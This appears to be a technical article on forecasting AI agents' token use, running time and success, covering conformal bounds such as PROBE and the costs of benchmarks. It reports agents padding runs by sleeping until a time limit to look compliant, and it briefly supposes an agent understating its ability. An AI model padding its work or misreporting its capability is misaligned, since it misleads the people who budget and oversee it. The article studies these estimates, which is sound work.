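A time limit and a token limit are hard to compare because an agent spends much of its time not writing tokens. For a run without parallel work,

elapsed time = (tokens written / generation speed) + tool time + waiting for the provider

*cua-speedrun* (2026) uses a similar calculation for agents that operate a desktop computer. To compare models fairly, it calculates generation time at 100 tokens per second for every model and adds the time spent in the computer environment. Opus generated an average of 1,795 tokens per task and Astra 1,579, so their generation times were about 18 and 16 seconds.

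The token bill grows differently, because every turn resends the history. Suppose the agent fixing the login bug takes one minute per turn, with 6 seconds for writing 600 tokens and 54 seconds for running tests. Each turn adds 1,200 tokens to the history, including the test output. After n turns, the total is

1,200 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 600 × n × (n + 1)

The agent would use 390,000 tokens in 25 minutes and about 2.2 million in an hour, so a single long run would reach the 2-million-token limit after about 57 minutes. Doubling the generation speed would save only 3 seconds per turn, whereas running the tests twice as fast would save 27 seconds. But faster tests would also make the agent use up its tokens sooner.

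McFadyen and colleagues measured this accelerating growth on SWE-Bench Pro, where 50 turns used about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns used about 16 million. Five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens, somewhat more than the factor of 25 that the formula predicts for long runs. Summarising the history slows this growth, so the conversion from turns to tokens also depends on the scaffold's settings.

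To convert time limits into tokens, they recorded how many tokens each run had used by the time the limit would have applied, averaged the results for each model and took the median across models. On TerminalBench, ten minutes came to about 0.9 million tokens and 3.3 hours to 7.3 million. The number of tokens used per hour appears to fall by more than half, but this may be partly because runs that finished early stopped adding tokens. A rate used to predict an unfinished run's token use should therefore be calculated only from runs that are still going.

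The data also has to come from the agent that will do the task. In *AgentTime* (2026), runs took an average of 85 minutes for Claude and about 18 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A one-hour budget that is ample for an average Codex run would therefore be too short for an average Claude run.

Five attempts run in parallel use the tokens of all five but take only as long as the slowest, or as long as the first success if someone is checking the results. They may also slow one another down if they share a test machine or reach the provider's rate limit. The owner might then not get five attempts done in 25 minutes, and the 83% forecast would hold only if all five still finished within the hour.

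## Asking the agent to predict its own success and cost

Most of the forecasts so far need results from earlier runs. A forecaster who has none can ask the agent, which can read the bug report and the code before it answers. There are four ways to get an estimate:

- a stated probability, such as a 70% chance of fixing the login bug
- a range for the cost, such as 300,000 to 900,000 tokens
- a plan for spending one budget on several jobs, which implies a forecast for each job
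- a reading of the numbers inside the network after it has processed the task

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) traces this research to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, and that larger models are better calibrated. In newer tests on coding and budgeting, most models still predict better than chance which tasks they are more likely to solve, but they expect to succeed too often, and newer or larger models are often no better.

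Internal readings are the least tested of the four for agents. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, with weights fitted to past successes and failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites work by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that predicts a model's accuracy this way from the question alone. Users of closed models can't use a probe because they have no access to the activations. The nearest equivalent for coding agents is the embedding method of Ge and colleagues, but it takes its readings from a separate open-weight model instead of the agent's own.

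### Probabilities before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks in one attempt, then had them try the tasks in separate sessions. The prediction prompt warned that a wrong prediction could have serious consequences. The researchers switched reasoning off because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its prediction.

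Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked tasks by likelihood of success better than chance (AUC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models.

To measure the cost of overconfidence, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. They used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, and gave each contract a 50% chance of being solvable. Accepting every contract therefore earns nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster averages 50 cents per contract offered.

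Each model received the results of its earlier contracts and a prompt stating that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. By the ninth contract, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 were accepting fewer contracts and earning much more. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly zero. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%.

The successful models improved their profits mainly by declining more contracts, and their AUC rose only slightly. Similarly, in the earlier five-job example, lowering the estimates without changing their order led to better decisions. Someone using an agent's stated probabilities can get a similar benefit by choosing the cutoff from past results instead of taking the percentages literally.

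The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so the bad decisions came mainly from bad estimates. This also suggests that the models reported the estimates they acted on, though an agent with a reason to understate its ability might not. Solvable and unsolvable tasks were probably easier to tell apart than usual, since Barkan and colleagues left out every task that only some models could solve.

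### Running time

For *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them. The tasks included exam questions, coding, office work and research. They then timed separate runs without a limit:

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 times too high | factor of 2.6 |
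| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 times too high | factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3 times too high | factor of 3.8 |

The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove its average bias. A similar correction would do little for Fable, because its errors are mostly scatter in both directions. If Fable forecasts 15 minutes for the login bug, a typical miss would be an actual run of 6 or 39 minutes.

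In another experiment, the researchers told the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the researchers asked for 16 times as much time on the same task, Astra ran 12 times as long and Fable 1.9 times as long. Most of this gap remained when they swapped Astra's and Fable's scaffolds.

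Astra can therefore follow a time limit much better than it can predict how long a task needs. However, it sometimes finishes on time only by filling the time left over. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks with tools. In 11 the agent was still doing useful work near the end, in 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and was sleeping until the time was up. The longest time requested for a task was usually 16 times the shortest, but the extra time improved the score on only about a quarter of tasks. The owner of the login bug needs a hard cap as well as an instruction, because a third of Astra's runs finished more than 5% late, though most of those were only slightly late.

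Agents need a visible clock to keep track of time. Sol's estimates of how long a finished run had taken were typically off by 7% when its session included time cues, but by a factor of 5.4 without timestamps and other cues. A scaffold that hides timestamps would therefore make it hard for the agent to update its time forecast during a run.

### Dividing a budget among tasks

Someone with a backlog of bugs has to decide which ones the agent should attempt. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models on this kind of planning, running ten of them both with and without extended reasoning. The tasks were 1,299 problems from mathematics competitions, graduate science, programming and an expert-level exam. The models had no tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

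Each model first attempted every problem once, and the researchers recorded whether it was right and how many tokens it used. The model then received the problems in pools of about 30, each with a budget of half the tokens it had used on those problems the first time. Before solving any, it had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allocate to each.

The researchers scored each plan against the recorded attempts in two ways. The *advisory* score subtracts the tokens each problem used in its recorded attempt from the budget, regardless of the plan's allocation, and stops when the next problem no longer fits. The *enforced* score subtracts the full allocation instead, and a problem earns a point only if its allocation covers the tokens used in the recorded attempt. For example, a problem that took 4,000 tokens earns nothing if the plan allows 1,000.

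They converted the points V into an efficiency:

efficiency = (V − V_random) / (V_best − V_random)

V_random is the average number of points earned by attempting the problems in random order, and V_best is the most points any plan could earn, given the records. If random orders earn 6 points on average and the best plan earns 10, a plan that earns 7 has an efficiency of 0.25.

The average efficiency was 0.10 for the advisory score and −0.60 for the enforced one. The enforced figure overstates how poorly the plans did, because the random orders in the comparison use recorded token counts and never have to guess an allocation. A fairer comparison keeps each plan's choice and order of problems but splits the budget equally among them. On the plans the researchers rescored, this raised the enforced efficiency from −0.57 to −0.13, so the models' token estimates were worse than having no estimates.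 The models gave 80% of the chosen problems too few tokens, typically a quarter of what was needed.

The allocations were also too small in pools made up entirely of problems that the model had already solved. In those pools, the models put the problem that needed less compute first in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. So besides attempting problems they can't solve, models are poor at predicting which solvable problems need little compute.

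Extended reasoning made the models more accurate but didn't consistently improve their plans. It helped more with spotting science questions that had no answer. Among the ten models tested both ways, extended reasoning raised the share of these questions they left out of their plans from 26% to 47%.

The recorded attempts can't show whether a model would write less if it knew its allocation. When the researchers told three models to stay within their own allocations, the models complied on only 6% to 37% of problems. They solved more problems than before, with gains ranging from slight to substantial, but some of the improvement could be luck from a second attempt. Most of the models in the study are small or about a year old, so the best current models may plan better.

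### Estimates revised during the run

An agent learns about a task by working on it, so later estimates should be better than early ones. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They gave each of ten models up to 70 tool calls per task and, after every call, asked the model to estimate its chance of success.

All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. For the Sonnet models, AUC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Only four of the ten models ranked their successes above their failures significantly better after the final submission than after the first tool call.

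Agents can still be very overconfident after finishing a task. Kaddour and colleagues found that a Gemini agent estimated, on average, a 77% chance that its finished work was successful, when the true success rate was 22%. Prompting the agent to look for faults reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their token use as well as their success. They recorded complete runs, replayed each one up to a given turn, and asked the same model how many more tokens it would need to finish. The model had to answer with a range or "impossible". Because they asked during a replay, the tokens used for estimates didn't count toward the run's total.

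The experiments tested five models on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), web-style search questions, SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse business. In the warehouse, the models had to predict their use of time, storage space and money instead of tokens.

For successful runs, they scored a range [L, H] against the true remaining cost R. A range that misses R scores 0, and one that contains it scores

1 − (H − L) / R, or 0 if that is negative

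If the agent needs another 400,000 tokens, a range of 300,000 to 500,000 scores 0.5, a range of 380,000 to 420,000 scores 0.9, and a range of 500,000 to 600,000 scores 0.

On SWE-bench, the ranges contained the true cost only 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, but GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges were right most often. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task. A separate test, run before the agents took any action, found the same bias on Sokoban and the search questions.

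For the choice between "feasible" and "impossible", the researchers used macro-F1, which averages a score for the feasible cases and a score for the impossible ones. Higher is better:

| Model | SWE-bench, first estimate | SWE-bench, all estimates | Warehouse, first estimate | Warehouse, all estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 51% | 33% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 38% | 33% | 65% |
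| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 58% | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% | 40% | 35% | 63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 35% | 41% | 61% |

Half the warehouse cases were impossible by design, so a forecaster who gave the same answer every time would score 33%. The two Claude models' first estimates were no better than that, and the other models' were only slightly better. Estimates made during the run were much more informative, but on SWE-bench, two of the five models did worse when the later estimates were included.

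Simple extrapolation can be at least as accurate as some of these estimates. If a business has spent $200,000 after 4 of 12 turns, extrapolation predicts that it will spend another $400,000 over the remaining 8. The models' estimates are usually more accurate than extrapolation for storage space, but often not for money.

### Stopping early

A forecast made midway is useful if it can stop a run that is going to fail. The models in *BAGEN* usually predicted failure late. On runs that failed, they still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

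Even so, ending a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Both the token savings and the loss of successful runs were greatest for GPT-5.2 Instant and smallest for Opus 4.7.

These savings seem large given how late the warnings come. One possible reason is that the rule acts on the *first* "impossible", even if the model would have changed its prediction a turn later. Long failed runs also account for more of the tokens than short ones. The savings were largest on SWE-bench and in the warehouse, and close to zero on the search questions, where runs ended after a few turns.

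Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of the task. Suppose half of all runs fail, each failed run uses 1 million tokens at $3 per million, and a fix is worth $30. A rule that cuts those tokens by half saves 75 cents per job. If it also lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points, it loses 90 cents' worth of fixes per job, so it isn't worth using. If failed runs use 2 million tokens, the rule saves $1.50 per job and is worth using.

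This calculation leaves out the tokens the agent uses to make its predictions. In a small experiment by Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, three models could revise their plans after every problem, and the revisions used on average three times as many tokens as the solutions. An owner could ask for a prediction every ten turns instead of every turn, but failing runs would then continue for longer before the owner stopped them.

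*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) counts this overhead against the agent's budget. A controller proposes possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and then assigns work or stops. With GPT-5.5, the system scored 71.5% on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild programs from scratch. A simpler controller with the same workers and the same limit on model calls scored 63.7%. The overhead can make results worse when the budget is small. The experiment tests the whole control system, so it doesn't show how accurately the controller estimated resource use.

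### Where the optimism comes from

Lin, Wang and colleagues considered four explanations for the optimistic estimates. Models might be unable to predict costs, be generally biased towards low estimates, fail to update, or recognise failure too late. Estimates did change during runs, though not always for the better, so a failure to update is not the cause. The researchers consider the general bias and late recognition confirmed, but these mostly describe the optimism without explaining it.

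The researchers tested whether models lack the ability to judge feasibility by training a small one, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban. Its judgments were correct only 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% after supervised fine-tuning (training on examples with the right answers). The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability before training. That is plausible, but half the test cases were feasible and half impossible, so guessing would have scored about 50%, well above the original score. Part of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the required format.

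Predicting the cost was harder. The model's predicted ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewarded narrow, correct ranges. Fine-tuning alone could also reach 47%, but the middle of the range was typically off by 49%, compared with 28% after both steps. Much wider ranges contained the true cost over 90% of the time but were too vague to be useful.

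Another possible cause is that agents mistake activity for progress. An agent that has edited files and run tests has produced a lot of text that looks like a solution, whether or not the code works. This would explain why the Sonnet models' confidence rose even on tasks they failed. None of these experiments tests the idea directly.

A general belief that tasks are easy doesn't explain all the evidence, because the agents in *AgentTime* usually overestimated their running time. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they may not conflict. An agent that underestimates its writing speed could also underestimate how many tokens it will write and still overestimate its running time. For example, an agent that expects to write 50,000 tokens at 20 tokens per second would forecast about 42 minutes, but would take only about 17 if it wrote 100,000 tokens at 100 per second. Ofengenden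 and Andriushchenko mention that assumptions about speed may influence time estimates, but their experiments don't test this.

### Correcting the estimates

Training helps mainly on the kind of task used for training. In *BAGEN*, the ranges trained models predicted contained the true cost 57% of the time on search questions and 79% of the time for warehouse spending. On SWE-bench, the trained model produced no ranges that could be scored and judged feasibility correctly only 29% of the time, so this kind of training can't yet be relied on to forecast the cost of coding tasks. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on the search questions, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their reward.

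Showing a model its past results takes fewer resources, but in the contract experiment it helped only some models and never completely removed the overconfidence. It is more dependable to correct the estimates outside the model, with a constant factor for time forecasts or a fitted curve for probabilities, although this leaves their ranking unchanged. Records of how many steps similar jobs took can also provide a forecast without asking the agent.

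## Statistical bounds on the steps an agent will need

A company that uses agents every day has records of how many steps its past jobs took. With those records and a rough predictor, it can produce a bound such as "at most 50 steps, right 90% of the time". The predictor doesn't have to be accurate, because the company can use the predictor's past errors to decide how much margin to add.

Suppose the predictor expects the login bug to take 20 steps, and the company has the predictor's estimates for 99 past runs. For each run, the forecaster divides the actual number of steps by the predicted number, then sorts the ratios. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.5, the bound for the login bug is 2.5 × 20, or 50 steps. If the new run is like the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 ratios. In 90 of those positions it is no larger than the 90th smallest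 past ratio, so the bound holds with 90% probability.

Statisticians call this *conformal prediction*. The *coverage* is the share of bounds that hold. A bad predictor gets the same coverage as a good one, but its bounds are wider. A run that never succeeds has an infinite ratio, so if ten or more of the 99 runs never succeed, the bound is infinite too.

### Adjusting the bound after every task

The 90% figure depends on new runs being like old ones, which stops being true when the company changes models or starts a different kind of project. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the bound after every outcome. Their method needs a predictor that can give a number of steps for any requested error rate τ. With τ = 0.1, for example, it gives the number that it expects to be enough 90% of the time. After each task, τ changes as follows:

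new τ = τ + η(α − e)

Here α is the target error rate, η is the step size, and e is 1 if the run took longer than the bound (a miss) and 0 if it didn't (a hit). With a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and τ at 0.100, a miss lowers τ to 0.091, which loosens the next bound, while a hit raises τ to 0.101, which tightens it slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so τ stays level only if one run in ten exceeds its bound.

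This works however the tasks change. If τ starts at 0.1, the share of misses after n tasks is within 0.91/(0.01 × n) of the target, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 tasks and 0.9 after 10,000. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the bounds fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 to predict stock-market volatility, and coverage over two-year windows varied around 90% about as much as it would by chance alone. With a fixed τ, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

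The proof relies on the method issuing an infinite bound when too many misses push τ below zero. Such a bound can't fail, so τ rises again.

### What stopped runs hide

The update needs to know whether each bound held, and a censored run that stopped short of its bound can't show that.

Bounds on an agent's steps come out too low if runs stopped at a step limit are recorded as finishing there or are dropped from the data. Suppose a company stops every run at 50 steps, and 70% of runs succeed by then. If it records the rest as finishing at step 50, "at most 50 steps" appears to be right for every run, but it is right for only 70% of them. If it drops the stopped runs, a bound that covers 90% of the remaining ones covers only 63% of all runs. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) warns that both shortcuts underestimate running times, and according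 to Hutter and colleagues, most early work on predicting solver runtimes used the first one. Counting every stopped run as exceeding the bound makes the bounds much too wide.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) presents a conformal method for such data, but it gives only lower bounds on survival time. Lower bounds are easier because a patient followed for three years has survived at least that long, but the record doesn't limit how much longer the patient will live. *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (2024) also gives upper bounds, but only for patients who resemble those with complete records.

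Candès and colleagues must also assume that, among patients with the same known characteristics, when observation stops is unrelated to how long they survive. Agent users routinely break this assumption by stopping runs that look stuck.

### Counting an observed miss four times

A company can avoid that problem by choosing at random which runs to observe. If it observes each run with probability 1/4, each observed miss represents four misses on average, so the update uses e = 4 for an observed miss and e = 0 for every other run, observed or not. With the same target and step size as before, an observed miss moves τ from 0.100 to 0.061, and any other result moves it to 0.101.

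If one bound in ten fails, the company observes a miss on 2.5% of tasks. The average change in τ is 0.025 × (−0.039) + 0.975 × 0.001 = 0, as it would be with full observation. But the individual changes are larger, so the bounds are less steady.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) used a variant for learning from an expert who gives only occasional feedback. The variant multiplies the change in τ by four after both hits and misses, and leaves τ unchanged when there is no observation. With the numbers above, a miss would move τ to 0.064 and a hit to 0.104.

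The weights matter most when some kinds of outcome are more likely to be observed than others. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) includes a simulation of this. As the simulated shift grew, an unweighted update's coverage of the outcomes it was meant to predict moved further from the target. Its coverage of the observed outcomes stayed almost exactly on target, so checking only those would not have revealed the problem.

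### How PROBE works

Lotan and colleagues built on these ideas in PROBE (Predictive Bounds for Online Budget Efficiency), which sets the bounds and also chooses which runs to observe. They imagine a company whose employees sometimes stop an agent early. The company can continue some of those runs in a sandbox to find out whether the bounds held, but the average number of extra steps per task is limited.

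For each new task, PROBE does the following:

1. It asks the predictor for a bound U at the current setting τ.
2. It chooses a probability π, then continues the run up to step U with that probability. Otherwise, it leaves the run where the employee stopped it.
3. It turns the result into an estimate of the error e.
4. It uses the estimate to update τ.

For the software tasks, the predictor consists of 99 small neural networks, one for each error rate from 1% to 99%. Their inputs are the lengths of past runs for the same model and code repository, and simple features of the text, such as its length and the number of error-related words.

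**The correction.** With the weights alone, every unobserved run counts as a hit. PROBE instead uses a second model's estimate of the probability that the bound failed, ρ, and makes up for it when it does observe a run:

e = (1/π if the run is an observed miss, otherwise 0) + ρ × (1 − 1/π if observed, or 1 if not)

Suppose π is one in four and the model estimates a 12% chance of a miss, when the real chance is 10%:

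| Result | How often | e, weights only | e, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not observed | 75% | 0 | 0.12 |
| Observed hit | 22.5% | 0 | −0.36 |
| Observed miss | 2.5% | 4 | 3.64 |
| *Average* | | *0.10* | *0.10* |

The average is correct despite the model's errors. The correction is meant to reduce the variance of e, but here it reduces it only from 0.39 to 0.36. It helps more when the model accurately predicts which bounds are likely to fail.

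PROBE updates a instead of τ, where τ = τ_max × e^(−a) and this e is the mathematical constant. A miss then lowers τ by a percentage. With a step size of 0.01, the observed miss in the table would move τ from 0.100 to 0.0965. Since τ can never reach zero, PROBE doesn't fall back on an infinite bound.

**Which runs to finish.** If the company budgets 15 extra steps per task and the bound is 60, it can observe a quarter of such runs from the start. PROBE carries unused steps forward, so it can give a later task a higher probability. Within this budget, it uses outcomes simulated by the second model to pick the π that should bring its coverage guarantee closest to the target. It never continues a run past U, because whether the bound held is clear by then.

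Every run must have some minimum chance of being observed, or the weights could become enormous. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), whose budgeting method PROBE adapts, describes how this problem arises when stopping points don't depend on the task. Few runs then reach a high bound, and those few get very large weights.

### The guarantees

PROBE's coverage guarantee is 90% minus a shortfall that depends on the data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, average coverage over n tasks is at least

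1 − α − (Γ + F − A)/n

Γ limits the accumulated calibration error, A is the running total of the corrections, and F allows for chance:

F = √(2n ln(1/δ)/g) + ln(1/δ)/3

where g is the minimum chance of observation. With 1,000 tasks, 95% confidence and a minimum chance of 10%, F/n is 0.25. That alone lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to about 65%. Γ is never negative and A averages zero, so the other terms will usually lower it further. It would take about 100,000 tasks to reduce F/n to 0.025. For streams of ordinary length, the measured coverage is therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

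The budget guarantee is more useful. The expected number of extra steps never exceeds the allowance, even if both models are bad, but actual use can exceed it by chance. For 1,000 tasks with an allowance of 15 steps each (15,000 in total) and no bound above 300, the theorem limits total use to about 20,500 steps with 95% confidence. Lotan and colleagues also describe a version with a hard cap, but it gives no coverage guarantee after the budget runs out.

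### Three experiments

Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following. Each test had 1,000 tasks and ten repetitions. They had no employee runs to build on, so every observed step counted against the budget.

They compared PROBE with the raw predictor and with the weighted update from before, which spends its budget as it becomes available. For the software tasks, with an allowance of 15 steps per task, the results were:

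| Method | Coverage, target 90% | Average bound | Coverage, target 80% | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw predictor | 81.7% | 80 | 69.8% | 63 |
| Weighted update | 84.2% | 85 | 72.4% | 65 |
| Weighted update with penalty | 97.4% | 258 | 91.3% | 192 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 | 79.6% | 80 |

PROBE came very close to both targets. For the 90% target, it assigned about 14,800 steps, whereas observing every run up to its bound would have taken up to 113,000.

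The comparison with the weighted update is less convincing. The main experiments use the version with a penalty, which adds a full miss for every unobserved run. With a step size of 0.0005 and most runs unobserved, this lowers τ from 0.1 to zero within roughly 200 tasks, after which the bounds stay near their maximum of 300. The version without the penalty adjusts too slowly. The raw predictor misses 18% of the time instead of 10%, so this step size lowers τ by only about 0.04 over the whole stream. PROBE probably used a larger step size, because its bounds changed far more than this one would allow. A better-tuned weighted update might have done about as well as PROBE.

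PROBE finds the setting that gives the coverage you asked for, but it doesn't make the predictions themselves any better. With a target of 80%, it reached 79.6% coverage with an average bound of 80 steps. The raw predictor, with a target of 90%, reached 81.7% coverage with the same average bound.

A simpler method might also have found the bound. The researchers split the runs at random, so there was probably little change over time to adapt to. The same number of steps would be enough for about 275 complete runs, and a single conformal correction based on those runs would typically give coverage within about two percentage points of 90%. PROBE should have a bigger advantage when tasks or agents change, but the researchers tested this only on synthetic data, in which the average outcome rose from 95 to 115.

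For retrieval and instruction following, the allowance was 25 steps per task. Lotan and colleagues present these results as graphs. On retrieval, the raw predictor's coverage was too low and the penalised update's was too high, while PROBE's was close to 90%, with much tighter bounds. On instruction following, the main result is that the number of steps used stayed close to the allowance.

### Run length is not time-to-success

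PROBE is meant to bound time-to-success, but only the instruction-following data record it. In the software data, the outcome is the number of entries in the run's log, whether or not the agent fixed the bug. Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, which describes the data set, reports that 13,389 of the 80,036 runs resolved the issue. The other 83% failed, often because the agent submitted a wrong fix or ran out of context. If the outcome had been time-to-success, a finite bound could have held for at most about 17% of the runs.

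PROBE's average bound of 113 therefore means that a run will probably have ended by then, successfully or not. The bound could help someone estimate costs, but it doesn't predict success. In these data, failed runs were longer, averaging 58 entries compared with 31 for successful ones. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get research software running, also found that run length didn't predict success. The two models that took the most steps did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex.

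The log's entries include the environment's replies as well as the agent's steps. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* gives an average of 26.4 turns per run for the same data, about half the number of entries, so a bound of 113 entries is about 56 turns.

The predictor's input may not have included the bug reports. Its text features come from the first entry in each log, which Nebius says is the system prompt (the general instructions given to the agent). If so, the predictor had little information beyond the model and the repository, and using the bug report as well might give tighter bounds.

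The retrieval test used the number of relevant documents listed for each medical query as a stand-in for the number of searches an agent would need, without running an agent. Only the instruction-following test used real conversations with a success check. One language model helped another satisfy a set of instructions, Python scripts checked the answers, and conversations stopped after 200 turns. This is the best test of PROBE's purpose, but unfortunately the main text reports how much of the budget was used instead of coverage.

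### Average coverage and unsolvable tasks

A perfectly calibrated 90% bound may not hold 90% of the time for a particular kind of job. If one job in nine is a database migration, bounds that hold for 50% of migrations and 95% of other jobs will hold for 90% of all jobs.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that average coverage doesn't guarantee useful bounds either. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90% coverage by issuing an infinite bound for nine tasks out of ten and a bound of zero for the tenth, but none of these bounds would be useful. Evaluations should therefore consider the width of the bounds as well as their coverage.

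The updates also assume that hits and misses are recorded correctly. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) found that random errors in these records made the bounds too wide.

Finite bounds can't reach 90% coverage if more than 10% of the tasks are never solved by the agent. Suppose that share is 30%, and nothing distinguishes those tasks in advance. Finite bounds then cover at most 70% of tasks. To reach 90%, a forecaster would have to issue infinite bounds for at least two thirds of all tasks. PROBE's theorem still holds if every bound is finite, but only because the shortfall it subtracts becomes at least 20 points.

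Forecasting the chance of success separately from the number of steps a success takes is more informative. If the agent solves 70% of tasks, and 90% of its successes take at most 50 steps, the chance of success within 50 steps is 63%. This figure is one point on the success curve, and it remains meaningful however many tasks the agent can't solve.

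## Forecasts compared with benchmark scores and trial runs

Instead of forecasting whether an agent will succeed at a new job, someone can look up the agent's average score on a benchmark, or run the agent on the job a few times and count the successes. The best choice depends mostly on how much compute and time a run takes and on how many trial runs would give as much evidence as the forecast.

### What each kind of evidence costs

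The $350 to $500 that Ge and colleagues give for evaluating an agent on SWE-bench Verified comes from a 2024 paper, and current agents cost more. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list the price of one pass over several benchmarks with the OpenHands scaffold, as of June 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
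| SWE-bench Multimodal (front-end work) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |
| GAIA (finding information) | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| Commit0 (new projects) | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 |

One SWE-bench Verified task therefore costs about $1.40 to $1.90. The range is much wider across all models and scaffolds. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports costs from 8 cents to $32 per task on a 50-task version of the benchmark. The cheapest model differs between benchmarks, so the price on one kind of work is a poor guide to the price on another.

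Longer tasks cost far more. *InferenceBench* (2026), which gives agents two hours to make a language model run faster, puts a 12-run evaluation at $70 to $1,650, or $6 to $138 per run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, or $475 per paper.

The expense of running agents discourages repeated runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, according to Hugging Face. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, ran each model once, following the practice of an earlier benchmark where one pass can cost thousands of dollars. One run per task is enough for a good average over hundreds of tasks, but it doesn't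 give the success rate on any one of them.

Forecasting a task's difficulty from its description takes fewer tokens than running the agent, but the saving depends on how many runs the forecast replaces. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, calculate that forecasting the difficulty of 100 tasks takes 4 million tokens, while measuring it with ten runs per task takes 100 million. Compared with a single run, a forecast uses 40,000 tokens instead of 100,000, a saving of only 60%. The real saving is probably larger, because coding agents often use far more than 100,000 tokens per run.

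For a typical bug, the options look roughly like this, with tokens at $3 per million:

| Evidence | Cost | What it reveals | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance forecast | about 12 cents | How hard the task looks, given earlier agents' results | Which jobs are worth trying? |
| Benchmark score | Nothing if published, otherwise $700 to $900 | The agent's average on other tasks | Which agent should I use? |
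| Three trial runs | about $5 | How this agent does on this task | How likely is the agent to succeed here? |

The 12 cents does not include the cost of the earlier runs needed to fit the forecasting model. Running a whole benchmark to learn about one bug makes no financial sense, because the same money would pay for hundreds of attempts at the bug.

### What the average leaves out

OpenHands' *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained* puts the newest models in the low-to-mid 90s on SWE-bench Verified as of July 2026. A June leaderboard snapshot on Hugging Face gives Claude Opus 4.8 an average of 72% over five benchmarks, including the four in the price table. A forecast for a new software task would differ greatly depending on which kind of figure it started from. Even if the task closely resembles those in SWE-bench Verified, it may be one of the few that an agent that scores 93% never solves.

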